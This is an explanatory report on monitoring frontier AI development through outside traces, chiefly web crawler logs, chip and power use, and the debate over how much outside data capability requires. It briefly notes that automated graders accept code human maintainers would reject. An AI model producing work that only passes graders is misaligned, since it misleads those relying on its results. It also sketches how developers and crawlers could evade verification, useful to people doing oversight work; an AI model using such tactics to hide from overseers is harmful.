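# Monitoring Real-World Data Gathering as Evidence of Advanced AI Development

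## The inference from outside traces to AI development

Frontier AI development is the training and improvement of AI systems at or near the highest capability of the time. A small number of companies do most of it, partly in public. They announce models, sell access to them and publish some account of how they made them. Unannounced development is harder to detect. A government could run a secret program, or a company could be much further along than its products suggest. Other governments would want to know about such work, either because they have signed an agreement to limit it or because they want warning of what a rival is building.

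One possible way to get warning of advanced AI development is to monitor its inputs. Building a frontier system takes data, computer chips, electricity, skilled people and money, and a developer has to get at least some of these from somebody else. Obtaining or using an input can leave a trace that an outsider can observe, such as a line in a website's server log, an invoice, or a plume of heat over a building. The argument is that because frontier development needs inputs and obtaining them leaves traces, anyone who watches for the traces can discover the development.

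The argument has three links (need, visibility and specificity), and any of them can fail while the others hold.

Need means that the developer has to get the input from outside. This condition fails if the developer already owns enough of the input or can produce it internally. Data is the obvious example of an input that developers might produce internally, since models can now generate some training material (synthetic data), but people disagree about how far this can replace outside data.

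Visibility, meaning whether outsiders can notice the work, depends heavily on the size of the computing cluster. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide (eight H100-equivalents). Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. The gap is slightly less serious than it looks, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and developers need more chips to find out which.

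Specificity means that the trace points to frontier AI development and not to some innocent activity that uses the same input. Many activities use a lot of electricity, for example. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the problem persists even among AI data centers. (An intelligence explosion is a burst of very fast progress in which AI systems do the AI research.) A data center that serves weak models to consumers looks very much like one that runs powerful models for the company's own use.

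### How a frontier model comes together

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, images or other data. The model guesses what comes next in a passage, and the training software compares the guess with the real continuation and adjusts the model slightly. This repeats an enormous number of times. Pre-training therefore needs bulk data, and much of it comes from crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in its training-data summary for Claude Opus 5 that it collected crawled text and images from March 2024 to July 2026, and that its crawlers may encounter most kinds of public online data.

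Crawling is only one source of training data. Anthropic's system card (a long technical disclosure) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 also lists public and private datasets and synthetic data. A private dataset may leave behind a contract with its supplier. Synthetic data from the developer's own model leaves no outside trace except higher electricity use.

Pre-training also takes a great deal of arithmetic, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (Inside Privacy, 2026) relays that report's estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If an H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, a reasonable working figure, such a run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 25,000 chips running continuously for almost four months. That many chips need a large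 building with a large power connection. The small experiments in Scher's paper needed around 10^21 FLOP or less, a hundred-thousandth as much.

Post-training then shapes the pre-trained model with examples, ratings and practice tasks. This takes far less data than pre-training, but people have to make much of it, so the developer hires contractors or buys from firms that employ them. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation, and that company's servers may hold a record of it. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the same safety report found that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training.

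Within post-training, reinforcement learning (RL) has the model try tasks and adjusts it according to a score. The tasks come in RL environments, which package them with a way to score the attempts, and somebody has to build these. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) repeats a description from Mechanize, a company that supplies RL environments, in which a single engineer spends a week on each environment and aims it at one failure observed in a frontier model. A website operator would see none of this work, and any trace of it would be in payrolls and purchase orders.

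Finally, the developer deploys the model, and customers' requests, corrections and results can be used to build the next one. Reed thinks that for most tasks outside programming, the useful data will not exist until models are deployed across the economy, so a fully secret project would be much less capable. Others dispute this.

Every stage uses chips, electricity, people and money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors that developers publicly listed for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* guesses that a secret intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main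 case. A private company would need to raise sums at that level from somebody, and the paper suggests it might do so while selling weaker models and keeping the best ones to itself.

### Who can see what

No single observer sees the whole process.

- Website operators see the requests that reach their own servers: the time, the network address, the pages fetched and whatever name the crawler gives itself.
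- Network companies that carry or filter traffic for many websites can notice a pattern across all of them, which no single operator could.
- Data suppliers know what they sold and who paid, though the buyer may be a front company.
- Rival AI companies see what customers ask of their models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes limiting Claude's help with requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building pre-training pipelines. To do that, Anthropic's systems have to recognize such requests.
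- Electricity utilities know the load at each connection, and usually hear about a large new one well before it opens. A developer with its own generators can avoid them.
- Satellite operators see construction, cooling equipment and heat.
- Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources and follow payments. Scher suggests that they might use financial records to spot chip rentals or hiring.
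- Insiders see the most. Baker and colleagues include in this group researchers and officials, but also construction crews, maintenance and security staff, suppliers' employees, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments.

Most of these parties hold the trace for their own reasons and have no duty to report it. A utility cares whether the customer pays, and a website operator who notices a heavy crawler will probably just block it. The traces also mean little separately, and neither party can combine them, since the operator who sees the crawl doesn't know about the chips and the utility that sees the load doesn't know about the data.

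### Who might be hiding something

The problem of monitoring AI development depends on who is hiding it. Scher sorts possible violators of an agreement into covert state projects, established organizations and poorly resourced researchers, and these categories are useful even when no agreement exists.

A known company may be doing more than it says. Scher's examples of established organizations include OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are generally law-abiding and very good at building AI. Outsiders already know where such a company operates and that it has chips, a power contract and perhaps a public crawler, so finding these reveals nothing new. They need to learn what has changed or what happens inside. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* describes how a company might hide its progress: give much of the research to AI workers, keep the remaining humans in separate teams, and use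 data centers that it built beforehand. Somebody might notice that the company has far more computing power than its public models could use. The paper doubts that outsiders would have the figures to work this out, and rates the scenario as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

A watcher may not know that a state program exists. The government can fund it, so it doesn't need to impress investors. It may be able to order domestic companies to hand over data, or use what government agencies already hold, in which case it won't make the purchases a watcher hopes to see. It is also likely to be good at secrecy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats sophisticated, well-resourced states as the primary threat to an agreement for similar reasons. But a state cannot easily keep the project small, at least if it wants to train frontier models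 rather than just test ideas.

Scher expects private groups with modest resources to be rogue academics and others with ideological motives, who would make progress slowly or through a quite new approach, if at all. If they worked on a few chips with public datasets that thousands of students also download, there would be almost nothing to observe. However, their wish to publish may give them away, and Scher thinks monitoring open research could catch people who break the rules openly.

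### Correctness, completeness and national technical means

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, and their terms apply here. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. The declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it includes everything it should. According to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checking correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted declared material, and checking completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared material.

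Checking declared activity can leave major undeclared activity undetected. For about twenty years, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared material at declared sites. In 1991 it uncovered a nuclear weapons program that Iraq had hidden. Accurate records at the declared sites would not have revealed the program, and the agency's member states made clear afterwards that it should look for undeclared activity as well.

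Baker and colleagues apply the same two terms, correctness and completeness, to AI. A declaration is complete only if there is no undeclared large cluster of chips and no undeclared large use of a known cluster. A secret state data center would violate the first condition, and a company that secretly trained a model in its own declared data center would violate the second. Completeness is harder to establish than correctness. An inspector can test correctness by visiting a site and comparing it with the declaration, but establishing completeness requires ruling out undeclared activity everywhere else. Finding no trace of hidden work is evidence of completeness only to the extent that such work would have left a trace.

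States search for undeclared things partly through national technical means, which are satellites and other methods of watching another state without its permission. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allow these methods and forbid interference with them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows its wording from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The 2025 drafters do not expect national technical means to catch every dangerous violation, and they add channels for insiders to report.

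These methods suit buildings, heat and radio signals, but satellites cannot read records of data gathering, such as a website's access logs or a data broker's invoices. Those records belong to private firms, quite possibly in a third country, so a government that wants them has to ask for them, compel someone to produce them or steal them.

### Why watchers start with chips

Most proposals for checking on AI development start with computing power and address data later, if at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General, gives five reasons for this.

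Computing power is necessary for frontier AI training, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because large-scale development fills data centers with physical equipment. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can take back a dataset that others have copied. It is quantifiable, so a rule can set a threshold in operations per second that an inspector can check. Few firms control its supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find other bottlenecks further up the supply chain, where three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

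Data compares badly on nearly all of this. It may be just as necessary, but it can be copied perfectly, many parties hold it, and its size is a poor guide to its value. A few thousand well-made RL environments could matter more than another billion web pages. Baker and colleagues compared the main inputs by how exclusively they are used for large-scale AI and by how much physical space they take up. They were looking for the input an inspector could oversee least intrusively, but the two properties also correspond roughly to specificity and visibility.

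| Input | How specialized to large-scale AI | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively specialized | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively specialized | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | Not specialized | Varies |

Chips are the only input that does well in both columns, which seems a good enough reason to start with them, but they are not sufficient. The UN board warns that smugglers may divert chips before they are installed in a secure site, and that a developer can get around location-based controls by renting computing power in another country. Nobody can reliably find small clusters, either.

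The comparison also understates the visibility of data gathering a little, because it measures physical footprint and the traces of data gathering are mostly not physical. A crawler that fetches a billion pages needs very little physical space, but it can leave a billion log entries on other people's servers.

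## Which data must come from outside the developer

Those log entries exist only if the developer fetches the pages, so the case for monitoring data gathering depends on how much data a developer has to get from outside. That amount varies greatly from one capability to another, and for some capabilities informed people disagree about it.

### Reed's case that developers need the world

Reed makes the fullest argument that the need is real. He disputes a popular forecast of an intelligence explosion, in which superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at practically everything) arrives within about a year of automated AI research, entirely inside the data center. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doubts that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow.

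Reed thinks models get good at the things they have practiced, and that they aren't developing a general intelligence that would carry over to everything else. He points out that their abilities are uneven, since models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Developers also seem to add skills one at a time, with RL environments built for the purpose. Reed concedes that RL may generalize better than this suggests, but he thinks AI companies would have demonstrated it by now.

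For most tasks, Reed continues, there is nothing to practice on. The internet has plenty of description, commentary and advice about how to run a company or negotiate a ceasefire, but hardly anyone recorded the steps as they took them and the results. He compares training on such writing to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. Reed guesses that teaching a model to program would take tens of billions of hours of human labor if the internet had never existed. He thinks developers face that situation for most kinds of work. Even ten billion hours is about five million people working full time for a year, which would be hard to hide.

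Reed is unconvinced by the usual reply that models will become more sample-efficient, meaning that they will learn more from each example, as people do. He doubts the track record of such gains, since much of the apparent improvement in algorithms seems to have come from better data. He also argues that even a model that learns a thousand times more from each example can't learn from examples it doesn't have. He is fairly confident, for instance, that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort.

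Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a developer could simulate the missing experience. The first is that an AI system in a closed data center would have to judge its progress by tests written inside it, and might become very good at the tests and not much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want by choosing, and that information doesn't exist until they choose, so even an extremely intelligent simulator couldn't supply it. Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and by about the fifth minute the other players have made the plan worthless.

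If this is right, a secret project could not reach broad superintelligence without using AI throughout the economy, and outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing such widespread use.

Reed allows some exceptions. An AI company could recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, though this would be slow, expensive and rather conspicuous. A company can also be its own customer for programming, and for some legal, marketing and communications work. The drone example suggests another exception, which he doesn't discuss. AI companies may lack battlefield data, but a state program could use its own army's.

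The argument about missing records seems solid for current models. The claim that no simulation could fill the gap is much more speculative, as Reed acknowledges.

### Learning on the job

Reed credits earlier versions of the idea to Herbie Bradley and Dwarkesh Patel. Bradley objects to treating an AI company as a "black box separate from the world" that can improve with no outside dependencies. Bradley also suggests that the mix of tasks in the economy shifts as AI spreads, so last year's records are a poor guide to what needs doing next. *Automation's Asymptote*, a sympathetic response to Reed in the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, similarly argues that developers can master benchmarks because benchmarks stay fixed, while the economy may never stop changing.

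Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, puts more weight on how models learn once they are at work. A model loses most of what it learns in one session before the next, except for any notes it writes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares this to teaching the saxophone to a line of students, each of whom gets one session and leaves notes for the next. If models could keep what they learn, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies work throughout the economy and one model absorbs all their experience. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes that prediction but disagrees with Patel's low opinion of what models can do without it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, disagrees more sharply and argues that simply scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from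 human learning.

Patel's version requires outside experience, though perhaps not a huge amount. In a passage on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants will each learn a lot but the millionth will probably learn little that the others hadn't. A developer that needs a few thousand placements could arrange them with one friendly conglomerate or a government ministry, which would be much easier to keep secret than a public launch.

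Current AI training methods need very large amounts of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood (a token is a word or piece of a word). Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

More computing power does not close this gap. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a model's error as

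E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to experiments. A bigger model reduces only the middle term. The published exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, and with these a developer that balances size and data optimally ends up with a size term about 0.82 times as large as the data term. Suppose that the developer now makes the model infinitely large, so that the size term vanishes. The data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 before the error is back where it started. That permits a cut in data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel puts it at roughly ten. Either figure is tiny beside a factor of 50,000, so a developer who wants to manage with human amounts of data needs a different way of learning.

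### Training without human examples

Chess programs can learn without outside data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After nine hours and 44 million games, it was stronger than Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero could score its own games because the rules of chess determine every legal move and who has won.

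For several years it was unclear whether language models could do anything similar. In 2025 Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* reported no signs of the kind of narrow, far-beyond-human skill that RL had produced in Go. Researchers were already trying, and in *Absolute Zero* Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a single model invent small programming puzzles and then solve them, with a computer running the code to check each answer. The model then did better at mathematics and programming than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems.

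"Zero" is a little misleading here, because the model had already been pre-trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human text. It also needed a computer to run the code and check its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025) tried self-play without this check in *R-Zero*. Their model answered each invented question many times and treated the most common answer as correct. It improved at first, but over three rounds the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. This is a small-scale example of Reed's worry, because the model had no independent way to tell whether it was right when the questions got harder.

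When a model's answers can be checked reliably, RL turns computing power into training data. Patel describes it as a form of synthetic data generation, because the model trains on its own successful attempts. This requires some initial successes. A thousand attempts will yield about ten solutions to learn from if the model solves the task once in a hundred tries, but almost certainly none if it solves it once in ten million. According to Patel, this is why developers still need enormous numbers of worked examples from human experts, which train the model until some of its own attempts succeed.

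Mathematics suits this method almost as well as chess does. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows logically, and it runs on the developer's own machines. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists work that AI has produced this way, including a Lean-formalized proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many formalized in Lean.

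An open conjecture has no human proof to copy, so results like these count against any general claim that models cannot go beyond the human record without contact with the world. They don't show that a developer could do without that record, because the systems that produced them first learned a great deal of human mathematics in pre-training.

Synthetic data is less reliable when there is no way to check it. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that training on purely synthetic data often works less well than training on a mix that includes some human data. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more hopeful. They think developers may get past a shortage of good data relatively smoothly by training on data that AI systems generate through interaction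 "in simulation and the real world". By including the real world, they concede part of Reed's argument.

### Who or what decides that an attempt succeeded

Whether a task requires data from outside the developer depends mostly on its success signal, which is the feedback the model receives when an attempt works. Such tasks might include producing a proof, a program, a protein or a product.

A proof checker running inside the developer's building can check proofs reliably and with little computation. A model can attempt millions of proofs and learn from every one, and the only trace visible from outside is the electricity used.

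The developer can also test programs in-house, but code can pass its tests and still be bad. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software problems. A developer that relied on the graders alone would overestimate its models. But it can get the more reliable human judgment in-house too, because it employs many programmers who use its models every day and complain when the code is poor.

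Finding out whether a newly designed protein works requires a laboratory. A model can design a protein to attach to a particular target, and software can predict whether it will, but the prediction may be wrong. Each result, including failures, is new data that can only be obtained by making the protein and measuring it. A developer without a laboratory has to send its designs to one, which will then have an order, a payment and physical samples. A developer with its own laboratory can avoid this, but it still has to buy equipment and materials. In either case, biological processes limit the pace of the work, and better chips do little to speed it up. If better models produce more designs worth testing, a secret program seeking new drugs or weapons might place more outside orders as its models improve.

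A developer needs buyers to test a product. Reed, borrowing an example from the writer Scott Alexander, writes that the only informative test of whether a new model is better at running restaurants is to open a restaurant. The result may take months and also depends on what competitors do and on customers' moods. The developer cannot get it without offering something to the public, so a secret project can test a product only by disguising where it came from.

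### The case that a closed data center is enough

Forethought's paper is the most detailed published argument against Reed's position. It covers data bottlenecks in general and its main text does not name Reed, but it offers a counterargument to nearly every step of his reasoning.

Following Bradley, the paper divides data shortages into quantity (more of the same), quality (better demonstrations of skills the data already covers) and coverage (skills missing from the data). Reed's argument is about coverage. Forethought agrees that coverage is poor for most real jobs, and that this could significantly delay the automation of AI research too, because little existing data shows good judgment about which experiments to run. But an AI company has unlimited access to AI research. It can record its researchers' screens, study where the model goes wrong and build practice tasks to match, without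 asking anyone outside.

Forethought then supposes that the company's automated researchers find a much more sample-efficient way to learn. It thinks a method developed on computer tasks would also work on messy real ones, because a learning algorithm is different from the network it trains. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Developers built the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savannah, and they can use it to learn string theory.

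Reed anticipated this reply and asks how researchers in a closed data center could tell a good general learner from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Forethought answers that digital tasks are already extremely varied. Researchers can take a method that works on coding problems and test it on World of Warcraft, accounting software and a convoluted government IT system, and a method that handles all of these will probably handle a warehouse. This seems a good answer to the question about testing, but it doesn't address the Hayekian point, because a brilliant learner still won't know what customers want until they choose. The same is true of a brilliant human newcomer, though, whom we would not usually call unintelligent. Much of the dispute is about whether superintelligence means already knowing how to do everything or being able to learn it very fast.

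Forethought does expect data problems inside the data center. Today's models understand Transformers well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI system invents a replacement in secret, no such writing will exist, and the next model will understand the new technique less deeply unless the developer generates many examples. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. Improving data quality also gets harder once models have overtaken the human experts they used to copy. Forethought expects these problems to slow progress, probably by less than a factor of two, but not to stop it from accelerating. The argument depends on an efficient learner that nobody has built yet. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, so it counts on some combination of approaches.

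Even an AI that learns efficiently has to see real work before it can do that work. Forethought suggests that for each job, a thousand people could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which would yield more than 300 years of experience in four months. The US government's standard classification lists 867 detailed occupations, so covering all of them would take close to 900,000 people. Fewer would be needed if jobs overlap or the AI learns very well, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing this secretly in an open society. Companies might also refuse to take part, since their data often protects them from competitors.

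### A brain in a box in a basement

A more extreme possibility is that traces of both data and computing power nearly disappear. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will eventually discover a quite different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain.

Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who works on making such systems safe, argues from the human brain that a simple and very powerful way of learning exists, though nobody has worked out what it is. The human cortex appears to be a fairly uniform learning system, and the plan for building it has to fit into a small genome. Humans used it, with no redesign, to invent farming, science and rocket ships.

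He guesses that training such a system from scratch might take something like one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of research, over at most two calendar years. He doubts that anyone would deploy the early versions, because the developers would not need the revenue and could spend their time improving the system. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could use the method once it was known.

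Byrnes does not estimate how much data the system would need, but Patel's figure for a human childhood, 200 million tokens, gives a rough idea. That is about a gigabyte of plain text, which anyone could download without attracting attention. Byrnes expects a finished system to read up on unfamiliar subjects as needed, which would look to a website operator like a person browsing. To learn something that nobody had written down, it would still have to run experiments or deal with people, and wait for the results.

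The brain is an existence proof, and the argument from the genome is hard to dismiss, but decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced the algorithm. The estimates of computing power also rest on Byrnes's own views about what the brain computes. He thinks such AI is probably 5 to 25 years away and stresses how uncertain this is. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, he admitted that he would probably not have predicted how capable language models had become. He still thought they struggled with novel tasks in fields where the internet has no data and developers have not commissioned any. He and Reed therefore largely agree about current models.

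No inspection of inputs would catch a project run in a basement on one graphics card. A government that finds no unusual web crawling, purchases or power use can infer something about projects that resemble today's, but almost nothing about one this small.

### Data already in hand

A developer may also need data without needing new data. Its stock is the data it already holds, such as a copy of the public web, licensed archives or years of customer conversations, and its flow is the data that keeps arriving. Collecting a stock may have left traces, perhaps years ago, but using it leaves none.

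Most usable public text has already been written, and it takes up little space. *Will we run out of data?*, a June 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of it, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At around four bytes per token, that is about 1.2 petabytes, which would fit on some 50 large hard drives in a single cabinet. A government that copied the web in 2025 could train on the copy for years without sending another request to a website.

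The same study projected that the largest training runs would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The 2022 version had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. The estimate moved later partly because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages work well and that models can usefully train on the same text several times. Patel's figure of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for frontier models in June 2026 suggests that the biggest runs are now near the lower end of the estimated stock. In September 2026 Forethought judged that limited quantity and quality were already somewhat reducing the gains from scaling pre-training. The shortage seems to have arrived roughly when projected, and so far it has slowed progress from pre-training without stopping progress overall.

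An old copy of the web loses its value as training data slowly. A model trained on it would not know about recent elections or the latest version of a programming library, but its ability to reason or prove theorems would hardly suffer, and it could look up recent facts when it needed them. Fresh crawling is therefore weak evidence of a developer's ability, and the absence of crawling is even weaker evidence that a developer lacks that ability.

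The shortage may also help watchers, because once all developers have the same public text, they have to get their advantage from expert-made examples, practice tasks, users and experiments. Much of that has to come from specific people or organizations, who will know about it. Established companies have a head start over a new state program because their past customers have already given them a large stock of private data.

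### Which capabilities need fresh outside data

Put together, the evidence sorts capabilities roughly as follows.

| Capability | Does it need fresh outside data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No, given an existing stock of text | Proof checkers judge attempts in-house |
| Programming | Mostly no | Tests and the developer's own programmers judge the results |
| AI research | Mostly no | The developer's own research supplies both tasks and results |
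| Protein design and other laboratory science | Yes, though the laboratory may be the developer's own | Someone has to run the experiment |
| Ordinary professional work | Disputed | Reed expects years of deployment, Forethought months of recording |
| Running companies, winning elections, fighting wars | Disputed, but probably yes | Success depends on how other people respond |

Automated AI research, the capability that worries many governments most, is near the top of the table. A company can develop it largely with its own staff, code and chips, so monitoring data gathering is less likely to give early warning of it.

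The disputed rows matter mainly because they affect how early a watcher would get warning. If Reed is right, a developer has to gather data from across the economy before its systems become broadly superhuman, so a watcher who notices has time to react. If Forethought is right, the developer first builds a superhuman AI researcher in private and then rushes to collect data on everything else. The rush would be very visible, but the superhuman AI researcher would already exist by then.

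## Collecting web pages and the records it leaves

Web crawling is visible to more outsiders than any other kind of data gathering, because every page a crawler fetches comes from somebody else's server. What they can conclude depends on what the server records.

### One crawl, step by step

A crawler starts with a list of web addresses, which may come from an earlier crawl. It takes one, finds the server that hosts the site and usually first requests a file called robots.txt, in which the site's owner states which crawlers may read which pages. Then it requests the page. The server responds with a status code, such as 200 for success or 403 for refusal, and sends the page if the request succeeds. The crawler saves the page with its address and the time, and adds any new links to its list. A crawler designed to limit the load on a site waits before requesting another page from it.

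Later, other software strips out the menus and code, discards duplicates and junk, and keeps the text that seems worth training on. This happens on the developer's own machines, where no outsider can see it.

The website's server writes a line in its log for each request. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) used logs of this kind from their university in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. Each entry gave the time, the page, the name the visitor gave, its network address (scrambled for privacy), the owner of its network, the status code and the number of bytes sent. A line might show that at 3:14 a.m. a visitor on Microsoft's network, using the name of OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, fetched a page about a flood in 1912 and received 41 kilobytes.

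Some of these details are more trustworthy than others. The server itself supplies the time and the page. The network address is hard to fake because the server has to send the page back to it, but it may belong to a rented machine or a stranger's home connection. The crawler's operator chooses the name and can enter anything.

### Checking a declared name

Large AI companies usually name their crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) lists the separate names that companies publish for gathering training data, building a search index and fetching a page at a user's request. OpenAI's are GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. A site owner can use robots.txt to turn away GPTBot and admit the other two, though nothing forces a crawler to comply. On October 7, 2026, only 18 of 569 startup websites disallowed at least one training crawler in robots.txt.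 Startups want to be found, so the result would be quite different for news publishers.

A website can check the name a crawler gives in two main ways. The crawler's operator can publish the ranges of network addresses it uses, which the website compares with the address in its log. Or the operator can sign each request with a secret cryptographic key and publish a matching key, which anyone can use to check that the signature was made with the secret one. According to *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025), Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other people's websites, accepts either method before it lists a bot as verified. *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish a way to verify their crawlers, but that websites can't confirm ByteDance's Bytespider or Perplexity's PerplexityBot in the same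 way.

The owner of the network a visit comes from is a rougher guide to whether the bot is genuine. Kim and colleagues found that 99.76% of visits under the name GPTBot came from a single Microsoft network. When one network accounted for at least 90% of a bot's visits, they treated visits from other networks as possible impostors, and they found such visits for 18 bots. Visits under the name of Googlebot, Google's search crawler, came from 23 unexpected networks, but these made up only 33 of 9,103 visits. The true rate of impersonation was probably higher, because the university's security tools had already blocked some impostors. Googlebot's name is useful to impostors because websites rarely block it.

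These checks protect websites from impostors. They do little to expose a secret project, which has no reason to claim a famous name or any name, but they let a watcher exclude the known crawlers and examine the remaining traffic.

### Crawlers that give no name

Kim and colleagues collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites over 40 days in early 2025 and grouped them into 761,956 sessions. Bots with recognizable names accounted for only 42% of the sessions. The rest came from people and from bots with generic or misleading names, and no field in the log distinguishes these bots from people.

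The study's main experiment tested whether crawlers follow the instructions in robots.txt. On one busy site, the researchers used four versions of the file in turn, each for two weeks. The first allowed nearly everything. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third asked most of them to visit only one section, and the fourth asked most of them to stay out. Average compliance, weighted by visits, was 62% for the delay, 31% for the single section and 26% for the full ban.

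Under the full ban, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot fetched only robots.txt. Bytespider, whose operator had not promised to obey, ignored the ban almost completely. Headless browsers, which are ordinary web browsers that a program operates without a screen, did the same. Scrapers that avoid identifying themselves often use headless browsers.

The experiment covered only one university site and ran each rule once, in a fixed order, so a change in a crawler's own schedule could look like a response to the rule. Some of the scoring was also generous, since a bot that visited only once counted as having respected the delay. For anyone looking for hidden AI development, the main problem is that the study scored only visitors with a recognizable name, such as GPTBot, so it provides very little evidence about a crawler that poses as a person using Chrome.

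Behavior can still reveal such a crawler. People open a few popular pages, load the pictures, and stop to sleep. A program copying a whole site requests thousands of pages at a steady pace, including many that nobody has opened for years. Its operator can spread the requests over many addresses so that none of them looks busy. Someone running a single website may then notice nothing, but a company such as Cloudflare can see the same browser settings and request patterns on thousands of sites at once.

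The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. Popular pages take fewer resources because copies sit in data centers close to readers, whereas bots request obscure pages that must come from the central servers. The foundation also reported that bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024.

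Around May 2025 the foundation also saw an unusual number of apparently human visitors, mostly from Brazil. After improving its detection methods and rechecking its records, it concluded that much of the surge had come from bots built to avoid detection. It had at first counted these bots as people, despite being one of the most experienced website operators in the world. Identifying them as bots did not show who had sent them or why.

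Network-wide data can have the same problem. Elbeyoglu noticed that from the week of September 21, 2026, Cloudflare's figures for AI bots visiting sites in Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Brazil and Belgium became almost identical. Most of the responses to these bots were refusals or other errors. The most likely explanation is one very large source of traffic. Its traffic is visible in the public figures, but they don't identify who runs it.

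### What the traffic figures measure

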